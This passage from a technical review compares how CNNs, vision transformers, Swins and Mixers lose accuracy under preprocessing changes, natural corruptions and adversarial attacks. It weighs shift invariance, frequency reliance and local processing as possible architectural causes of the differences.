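### How much CNNs and transformers lose

The table gives the drops in clean accuracy, in percentage points, for networks from *SysNoise* in three groups of roughly similar accuracy.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Decoder, average | Resizer, average | Resizer, worst | Colour format | INT8 | All changes together |
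|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2-1.4 | 75.8% | 1.01 | 1.65 | 2.15 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 5.04 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.4% | 0.98 | 0.75 | 1.69 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 3.95 |
| ViT-Tiny | 75.6% | 1.04 | 0.99 | 1.79 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 3.21 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 82.0% | 0.71 | 0.99 | 1.74 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 2.65 |
| ViT-Small | 81.6% | 0.57 | 0.37 | 1.01 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 2.68 |
| Swin-Tiny | 81.3% | 0.18 | 0.42 | 1.76 | 1.21 | 0.76 | 4.93 |
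| EfficientNet-B4 | 83.4% | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.93 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 2.32 |
| ViT-Base | 84.6% | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 1.12 | 2.89 |
| Swin-Base | 83.5% | 0.11 | 0.21 | 1.27 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 3.59 |

CNNs are not generally more robust than vision transformers to changes in the decoder or resizing method, the two kinds of system noise that RobustART measures. ViT-Tiny loses slightly more accuracy than ResNet-50 on both, while ViT-Small loses less than EfficientNet-B3 on both. The Swin models lose the least when the decoder changes. Their average loss from resizing is also small, but Swin-Base loses six times its average with the worst resizing method.

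The smallest networks lose far more accuracy than any typical CNN or transformer. MCUNet, a CNN for microcontrollers with 320 kilobytes of memory, loses 4.0 points on average when the resizing method changes and 9.3 points with the worst method.

The four MobileNetV2s in *SysNoise* have the same clean accuracies as Wang and colleagues measured for their own MobileNetV2s with DALI, and their decoder drops match the gaps between DALI and the other three decoders. Those three give almost identical results, so the "decoder" drop is the accuracy lost by switching away from DALI. Some of that loss may come from resizing, because DALI had also resized the training pictures. The resizer column includes the same switch away from DALI, so the two columns partly measure the same thing.

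Colour format separates the families more clearly. Every ViT and Swin loses at least 0.46 points, while no CNN in the benchmark loses more than 0.26. The researchers don't explain this gap. They conclude that larger networks of the same family tend to lose less from system noise, but the larger ViTs here lose more. From ViT-Tiny to ViT-Base, the loss doubles for colour format and rises from 0.68 to 1.12 for INT8.

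No network loses more than 0.05 points from FP16, so FP16 gives no reason to prefer either family. ViT-Base loses the most from INT8 of any network in the benchmark, but the transformers' INT8 losses overlap with those of the CNNs, which range from 0.04 to 0.82 points. Attention alone probably isn't the cause, because OPT, a family of language models that also use attention, loses at most 0.48 points from INT8 on four language tasks. The tests also leave out training methods that prepare a network for INT8, which could probably reduce these losses.

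The accuracy lost to several changes together isn't the sum of the separate losses. INT8 lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by only 0.06 points on its own, but by 1.09 when other changes are already in place. Swin-Tiny loses 4.93 points from the combined changes, a point more than the sum of its worst individual losses. The totals also aren't directly comparable between families, because the max-pooling change applies to the ResNets but not to the transformers.

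### Augmentation, adversarial training and mixed preprocessing

Defences that help against other kinds of noise do little here. In *SysNoise*, augmentation methods such as AugMix made a ResNet-50 less sensitive to the decoder and the max-pooling change, but more sensitive to resizing and number format. Test-time adaptation, which adjusts a network during use so that its predictions become more confident, made CNNs much less robust. ResNet-50's average loss from resizing rose from 0.75 to 4.67 points. ViT-Base's loss rose only from 0.43 to 1.07, but Swin-Base's rose from 0.21 to 3.43, so being a transformer doesn't protect a network.

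Studies disagree about whether adversarial training helps. In *SysNoise*, it increased the losses of two CNNs on four of five kinds of noise, and Tang and colleagues found that it made CNNs less robust to system noise. But Wang and colleagues found that it made a ResNet-50 less sensitive to the resizer. The standard deviation fell from 2.27 for an ordinary network to 0.42 for one trained against ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255, though accuracy also fell, from about 76% to 53%.

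This conflict could arise partly because the ordinary network in that test was unusually sensitive to resizing, so it had a lot to gain from adversarial training. The choice of reference also matters, because *SysNoise* measures losses relative to DALI. With DALI, the adversarially trained network is 1.7 points more accurate than with Pillow, whereas the ordinary one is 0.6 points less accurate. Using DALI as the reference would therefore make adversarial training look harmful even if it reduced the differences among the other resizers.

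A simpler defence is to vary the preprocessing during training. Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with a randomly chosen resizer at each step. Its accuracy stayed between 75.8% and 76.4% across all six resizers, with a standard deviation of 0.27, lower than that of any network trained with one resizer. Training this way barely reduced clean accuracy. But the network had trained with every resizer in the test, so the result doesn't show how accurate it would be with an unfamiliar one. The experiment also didn't include a transformer or Mixer.

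The evidence for training on a mixture of decoders is weaker. A ResNet-50 trained on images decoded with Pillow lost 1.1 points of accuracy with FFmpeg, while one trained on a mixture of three decoders lost almost nothing. But FFmpeg made no difference to the 13 pretrained CNNs. An appendix to *SysNoise* also repeats the accuracies for networks trained with Pillow and OpenCV (75.310% and 75.368%) as results for a different decoder, which uses a neural network. At least one of the tables is probably wrong, so the benefit of mixing decoders remains uncertain.

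### How well the evidence supports RobustART's ranking

*SysNoise* doesn't confirm RobustART's result that CNNs are more robust than transformers to system noise. It doesn't refute it either, because RobustART trained all its networks with nearly the same plain recipe, while *SysNoise* used each model's usual one. Its ViT-Base probably also had extra training data, since its clean accuracy of 84.6% is well above the 81.8% that Bai and colleagues reached with a DeiT-B trained on ImageNet alone. CNNs may be more robust to system noise than poorly trained ViTs, but not more robust than well-trained ones.

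The three studies aren't independent, either. Yan Wang worked on all of them, and Ruihao Gong and Fengwei Yu worked on both RobustART and the original ImageNet-S. An outside team could test the ranking by training a ResNet, a ViT and a Mixer of similar size and accuracy with several resizers. Such a test matters most for the Mixers' last place, because neither *SysNoise* nor the study by Wang and colleagues includes a Mixer.

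## Tests of whether the architecture itself is the cause

RobustART ranks CNNs last against attacks and first on natural corruptions. If architecture causes this pattern, something in the design of CNNs should make them both easier to attack and better at handling fog or blur. Researchers have proposed three candidates: CNNs treat all positions in an image alike, they rely more on fine detail, and they combine neighbouring pixels before distant ones. Most of the experiments behind these proposals test only attacks, so they can at most help explain why CNNs rank last against attacks, not why they rank first on natural corruptions.

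### Treating all positions alike

A shift-invariant network gives the same answer wherever an object appears in the picture. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) argues that this useful property can also make a network easier to attack. Its simplest example has two training pictures, one with a white dot (pixel value 1) and one with a black dot (−1), each on a grey background (0).

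A network that can use position only has to check the pixel where the dot is. An attacker has to change that pixel from 1 to 0 to reach the boundary between the classes, a change with an ℓ2 length of 1. A linear classifier that must recognise the dot anywhere can't single out a pixel. It does best to give all $d$ pixels the same weight and classify the picture by their sum, which is 1 for the white dot. An attacker can bring the sum to zero by subtracting $1/d$ from every pixel, and the length of that change is

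$$\sqrt{d\cdot\left(\tfrac{1}{d}\right)^2} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

For a 224 by 224 pixel grey-scale picture, this is 1/224, or about 0.0045. A slightly longer change flips the label, although the white dot is still plainly visible.

The argument extends to other pictures. Let $x^s$ be picture $x$ shifted by $s$ pixels, where pixels that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite one. The average score that a linear classifier with weights $w$ gives to all the shifted versions is

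$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{s} w^\top x^{s} = \frac{1}{d}\Big(\sum_i w_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i x_i\Big).$$

A classifier that separates two classes at every shift must also separate these averages, which depend only on each picture's total brightness. Two classes with similar brightness therefore lie close to the boundary, even if they look very different. Singla and colleagues prove a similar result for infinitely wide two-layer networks trained on a picture and its negative. When they trained real networks on the dots, an attack had to have a length of about 1 to succeed against a fully connected network, but only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ against a CNN.

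Benz and colleagues tried a similar test with stripes. They trained three small networks on two pictures, one with a vertical black stripe in the centre of a grey background and one with a horizontal stripe. They then ran C&W and DDN, another attack that looks for the shortest successful change:

| Network | Parameters (millions) | ℓ2 length, C&W | ℓ2 length, DDN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 4.59 | 12.55 | 17.36 |
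| Fully connected | 4.82 | 25.06 | 25.39 |
| ViT | 4.88 | 27.82 | 59.99 |

Both attacks need a smaller change to fool the CNN than to fool the fully connected network. The ViT's figures are less reliable. DDN's change there is more than twice as large as C&W's, so DDN clearly missed smaller changes, and C&W may have missed some too.

The attack draws one stripe of the opposite class in the centre of the picture when it targets the fully connected network, but draws stripes all over the picture when it targets the CNN. If the CNN adds up evidence from $k$ places, the attacker can replace one stripe of strength $a$ with $k$ stripes of strength $a/k$. The total evidence stays the same, but the ℓ2 length falls by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$, so four equally effective stripes would halve it. The ViT's perturbation consists of square patches, probably because the network cuts the picture into patches.

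The stripes illustrate Singla and colleagues' idea but don't test their theorem. If both stripes are the same size, the two pictures have the same total brightness, so no shift-invariant linear classifier can separate them. The CNN must use its non-linear layers to detect the stripe's direction, and the theorem doesn't predict how robust those layers are.

An experiment with two training images also can't show how networks handle real photographs. A fully connected network can succeed in this experiment by checking only the centre, and it isn't penalised for failing on a stripe near the edge. A network for photographs has to recognise a dog wherever it appears in the image, so even a ViT must learn some tolerance to shifts. The three networks also differ in other ways, and Benz and colleagues call the link to shift invariance vague.

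Singla and colleagues provide a better-controlled test on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits 28 pixels wide. They trained CNNs with a single layer of 1,000 filters, each as large as the image. Without padding, each filter fits in only one place, so the network is fully connected. With more padding, the same filters are applied at more positions. The share of predictions that stayed the same after a random shift rose from 18% without padding to 98% with 28 pixels of padding. The more shift-invariant networks were less robust to PGD under both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. Since the size and number of filters stayed the same, this is good evidence that shift invariance can reduce adversarial robustness, at least on small images of digits.

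The evidence on ImageNet is weaker. Singla and colleagues compared two ViTs and two BiT ResNets, all pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The ViTs resisted PGD better, and their predictions changed more often after a shift. But the gap was modest, with consistent predictions 83.5% of the time for ViT-B/16 and 87.2% for the smaller BiT, and the networks differ in many other ways. Even with ideal padding, a standard ResNet is exactly invariant only to shifts by multiples of $2^5 = 32$ pixels, because it halves the width of its maps five times.

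Shift invariance can also increase robustness, depending on the data. Singla and colleagues compared a fully connected network with a CNN on two synthetic data sets, one made of random vectors at right angles to one another and the other of sine and cosine waves. With 50 vectors per class, the average length of a successful attack on the random vectors was 0.113 for the fully connected network and 0.033 for the CNN. On the waves it was 0.129 and 0.272, so the CNN was more robust. A shifted wave is a mixture of the sine and cosine at the same frequency, so shifting adds nothing new to the class.

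This explanation correctly predicts that Mixers resist small attacks better than ResNets, because a Mixer's token mixing uses different weights for different positions. But it doesn't predict RobustART's ranking on natural noise. Fog and random noise don't move an object, so a network gains little from recognising it in other positions.

### Fine detail and coarse shapes

A Fourier transform describes a picture as a sum of waves. Low frequencies are slow changes across the picture, such as a bright sky above dark ground, and high frequencies are fast changes, such as fur or sharp edges. A low-pass filter keeps only the low frequencies. With $\mathcal{F}$ the Fourier transform and $M$ a mask that is 1 for the frequencies to keep and 0 for the rest, the filtered picture is

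$$x_{\text{filtered}} = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(\mathcal{F}(x)\odot M\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. A high-pass filter uses a mask that keeps the high frequencies instead.

Both low and high image frequencies help with classification. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues trained and tested networks on heavily filtered ImageNet pictures. The networks had over 30% accuracy on low-frequency pictures that looked like blobs of colour, and over 50% on high-frequency detail that people could hardly see. Two networks could therefore reach similar clean accuracy while relying on different frequencies.

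Benz and colleagues tested standard, publicly released networks on filtered images. As low-pass filtering removed more fine detail, the CNNs lost accuracy faster than the ViTs. The ResNet-50 with extra pretraining data started out ahead of ViT-L/16 but fell behind it under strong filtering. When they removed coarse detail instead, the ViTs lost accuracy fastest. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) also reports that CNNs depend more on high-frequency texture than ViTs do.

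Shao and colleagues filtered the attack instead of the picture. They computed a PGD perturbation, kept only its coarse or its fine part, and added that part to the picture. These are the accuracies at two attack budgets, 0.001 (about 0.26/255) and 0.01 (about 2.6/255):

| Network | Clean | Fine part, 0.001 | Fine part, 0.01 | Coarse part, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7 | 66.3 | 33.4 | 55.8 |
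| Mixer-B/16 | 73.8 | 56.6 | 6.7 | 60.0 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 82.7 | 53.1 | 6.8 | 76.4 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 77.6 | 47.7 | 3.3 | 59.0 |

The fine part of the perturbation does much less damage to the ViT than to the other networks. Comparing the fine and coarse parts is less informative, because the high-pass filter keeps 192 × 192 of the 224 × 224 frequency components (73%) and the low-pass filter keeps only 32 × 32 (2%). The fine part could look more harmful because more of the perturbation passes the high-pass filter.

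Shao and colleagues filtered each perturbation after the attack had finished, so the attack didn't search for the most damaging high-frequency pattern. If attacks on a ViT put more of their change into low-frequency patterns, the high-pass filter would remove more of the perturbation and make the ViT look more resistant to high-frequency perturbations than it is. An attack that searched only among high frequencies would avoid this problem.

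Shao and colleagues also compared pictures of the networks' early features. Edges and lines were clear in the CNNs' features but hard to see in those of ViT-B/16. However, the researchers had enlarged the ViT's input to 1,792 pixels a side to get feature maps of equal size. Each 16-pixel patch therefore covered only 2 × 2 pixels of the original picture, which left few edges for the ViT to detect within a patch. The enlargement may partly explain why the edges and lines were hard to see.

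### Attention as a low-pass filter

Self-attention could explain why a ViT relies less on fine detail. Its output is a weighted average, and averaging smooths out rapid changes. If a row of patches has the values 0, 10, 0, 10, attention with equal weights turns all four into 5, and the alternating pattern disappears. A convolution can have negative weights, so it can make the pattern stronger. For example, a filter with weights −1, 2, −1 gives 20 at an inner patch with value 10 and −20 at one with value 0.

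Park and Kim (2022), in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, measured this effect in trained networks. Attention layers usually weakened high frequencies relative to low ones, while convolutions and the ViT's own MLP layers strengthened them. The main exception was at the start of the ViT, where attention also strengthened high frequencies. Random high-frequency noise hurt a ResNet more than a ViT, while low-frequency noise hurt the ViT more. Park and Kim trained both networks from scratch on ImageNet with the same DeiT-style recipe, so the recipe can't explain this difference.

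*Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) argues on theoretical grounds that attention blocks can act only as low-pass filters. Multiple attention heads, MLP layers and skip connections (which add a layer's input to its output) can slow the loss of fine detail but can't selectively restore it. The exception Park and Kim measured suggests that this theory describes the effect of stacking many layers better than it describes each trained layer.

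Smoothing by attention isn't enough to make a network robust. Park and Kim found the same smoothing in Swin, but Swin-S did worse than an ordinary ResNet-18 in Shao and colleagues' AutoAttack tests.

Mixers are another problem for the frequency explanation. At a budget of 0.01, the fine part of the perturbation leaves Mixer-B/16 with 9% of its clean accuracy, close to the ResNeXt's 4% and far below the ViT's 44%. Benz and colleagues also conclude from their filtering curves that Mixers behave more like CNNs than like ViTs. In their PGD test at 0.3/255, however, Mixer-B/16 was about as robust as ViT-B/16 and much more robust than ResNet-50. If reliance on fine detail determined adversarial robustness, Mixers should be about as easy to attack as CNNs.

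Frequency may still explain part of the difference. At the smaller budget of 0.001, the Mixer's accuracy against fine perturbations is between the ViT's and the ResNeXt's, as it is under AutoAttack.

Architecture alone also doesn't determine how much a model relies on fine detail. In Liu and colleagues' measurements, adversarial training reduced this reliance in both ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B, and the reductions were much larger than the difference between the two models.

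### Which corruptions should a ViT handle well?

If ViTs rely on coarse detail, they should cope well with corruptions that mainly change fine detail and badly with those that change coarse detail. Yin and colleagues measured where each corruption falls. For a corruption $C$ and a high-pass filter $H$, the high-frequency share of the change is

$$\frac{\|H(C(x)-x)\|^2}{\|C(x)-x\|^2}.$$

Gaussian noise is spread evenly over all frequencies, so it has far more high-frequency content (fine detail) than a natural picture. Many kinds of blur mainly remove fine detail, while fog and loss of contrast mainly change coarse detail.

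Yin and colleagues tested CNNs trained with Gaussian noise, trained adversarially or given a low-pass filter in front of the network, all of which made them rely more on low frequencies. These CNNs did better on noise and many types of blur but worse on fog and reduced contrast. In one case on CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered accuracy under the most severe loss of contrast from 85.7% to 55.3%.

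The next table applies this pattern to ViTs and compares it with results from two studies. Benz and colleagues compared released ViTs with ResNets, and Paul and Chen compared ViTs with BiTs.

| Corruption | Prediction for ViTs | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Ahead of CNNs | Ahead, but by less than on zoom blur or snow |
| Blur | Mostly ahead | Ahead, with a large lead on zoom blur |
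| Fog | Behind | Ahead of BiTs |
| Contrast | Behind | Behind BiTs |

The prediction fails for fog. The small lead on Gaussian noise is also hard to reconcile with it, since the noise has so much of the fine detail that ViTs supposedly ignore. The contrast result fits the prediction, but the ViTs and BiTs also differed in training recipe, and the preprocessing may have disadvantaged the BiTs.

Even among CNNs, frequency doesn't always predict robustness. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same frequency profile as fog. It became more robust to low-frequency changes, but its accuracy in the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. Noise can have the same frequencies as fog and still change an image very differently.

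More importantly, the frequency explanation does not fit RobustART's ranking for natural noise. Seven of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C are noise or blur, while Yin and colleagues single out two, fog and contrast, as low-frequency. A network that relies on coarse detail should therefore do well on ImageNet-C overall, as well as against attacks with fine perturbations. Bai and colleagues and Benz and colleagues did find that transformers did better on corrupted pictures, but RobustART gave ViTs a low score. The plain training recipe offers another explanation for that score.

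### Local processing inside transformers

A third way to test for an architectural cause is to look at transformers that process neighbouring pixels together, as CNNs do. Shao and colleagues attacked three kinds: T2T-ViTs, Swins and ViT-B/16-Res, which first passes the picture through a ResNet. The attacks below have a budget of 0.001:

| Network | Local processing | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
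| ViT-B/16 | None | 75.7 | 48.9 | 39.8 |
| ViT-B/16-Res | ResNet | 84.0 | 45.5 | 27.7 |
| DeiT-S/16 | None | 77.7 | 48.9 | 30.2 |
| T2T-ViT-14 | Merged patches | 80.1 | 37.1 | 12.9 |
| Swin-T | Windows | 78.8 | 33.5 | 6.8 |
| DeiT-B/16 | None | 81.3 | 46.6 | 20.4 |
| Swin-S | Windows | 81.8 | 40.0 | 7.9 |

Networks with added modules for local processing have higher clean accuracy than their plain counterparts but lower accuracy under attack. Shao and colleagues suggest that these modules learn edges and lines, which help on clean images but are easy to disturb. Their tests with filtered attacks support this explanation. At an attack budget of 0.01, the hybrid ViT-B/16-Res has 7.3% accuracy against the fine part of the perturbation, compared with 33.4% for ViT-B/16. Against the coarse part, the hybrid has 79.0% accuracy and ViT-B/16 has 55.8%.

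The size of the effect depends on which models are compared. Shao and colleagues compare T2T-ViT-14 with ViT-S/16, which scores 35.2 points higher under AutoAttack. But ViT-S/16 has more than twice as many parameters and was pretrained on 14 million extra images. DeiT-S/16, which has the same number of parameters as T2T-ViT-14 and used no extra data, scores 17.3 points higher than T2T-ViT-14, about half the gap.

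Training could account for the remaining gaps, since the AutoAttack accuracies of released ViT-B/16 models with different training differ by more than those of any plain network and any local network in the table. Higher clean accuracy can also come with lower robustness in networks without local modules. DeiT-B/16 is 3.6 points more accurate than DeiT-S/16 on clean images but 9.8 points less accurate under AutoAttack.

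Shao and colleagues also argue that more transformer layers make a hybrid more robust, citing scores under AutoAttack of 20.8% for T2T-ViT-24 and 12.9% for T2T-ViT-14. T2T-ViT-24 has ten more transformer layers, but it also has wider layers and nearly three times as many parameters, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention.

Swin also combines several changes, since it computes attention within windows, starts with 4-pixel patches instead of 16-pixel ones, and shrinks its feature maps in stages. Its low AutoAttack scores fit Tang and colleagues' finding that Swin behaves like a CNN, but any of these features could be responsible.

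Adversarial training reverses the pattern, with more local processing accompanying greater robustness. Singh and colleagues made a ViT-S more robust by replacing its patch layer with a few small convolutions, and Liu and colleagues' Swins were more robust than their plain ViTs. Local processing may encourage an ordinarily trained network to use fragile details, but it doesn't prevent a network from learning robust ones when it is trained adversarially.

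Local processing also doesn't explain why CNNs would do better on natural noise. Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T both process images locally, but in Wang, Bai and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-C, Swin-T made more errors than DeiT-S and ConvNeXt-T made slightly fewer.

### Replacing one component at a time

The most direct test changes one component and keeps the training the same. Park and Kim varied the range of attention this way in a small ViT trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. Each patch could attend to the whole 8 × 8 grid of patches, to a 5 × 5 neighbourhood or to a 3 × 3 neighbourhood. The 5 × 5 version had a lower test error than the global one, so long-range attention isn't what made this ViT accurate. The 3 × 3 version had similar clean accuracy to the 5 × 5 version but was much less robust on CIFAR-100-C, the corrupted version of the test set.

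Park and Kim also replaced the convolution blocks in a ResNet-50 with local attention, one by one from the end of the network. Attention in the last stage raised accuracy on CIFAR-100. One attention block at the end of the second stage also helped, but two or more in the third stage reduced accuracy. The best hybrid outperformed the CNNs in the comparison on both clean and corrupted images, even though CNNs normally beat ViTs on such a small dataset. The effect of attention therefore depends on its position in the network, which a ranking of whole architecture families can't show. The result also contradicts the idea that attention itself makes a network less robust to natural corruptions.

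Park and Kim attribute part of the benefit to a flatter loss surface. They found smaller curvature in a ViT than in a ResNet, whereas Chen and colleagues found the opposite. The two groups measured curvature differently. Park and Kim computed the loss on augmented images and included the penalty for large weights, and they argue that leaving these out gives misleading results. Until someone applies both methods to the same networks, curvature is weak evidence for either architecture.

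The closest test for adversarial robustness is Singh and colleagues' comparison of ViT-S with an isotropic ConvNeXt. Attention made almost no difference when the networks had no convolutional stem. Both networks were adversarially trained, so the result may not hold for networks trained without adversarial training.

Park and Kim's replacement experiment measured accuracy on clean and corrupted pictures but didn't include adversarial attacks. Attacking the same series of networks at small perturbation budgets would test whether attention can produce both halves of RobustART's ranking, which are greater resistance to attack and lower accuracy on corrupted pictures. If it can, each replacement that makes the ResNet harder to attack should also make it worse on corrupted pictures. The network that did best on CIFAR-100-C combined convolution and attention, which already goes against the prediction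 about corrupted pictures.
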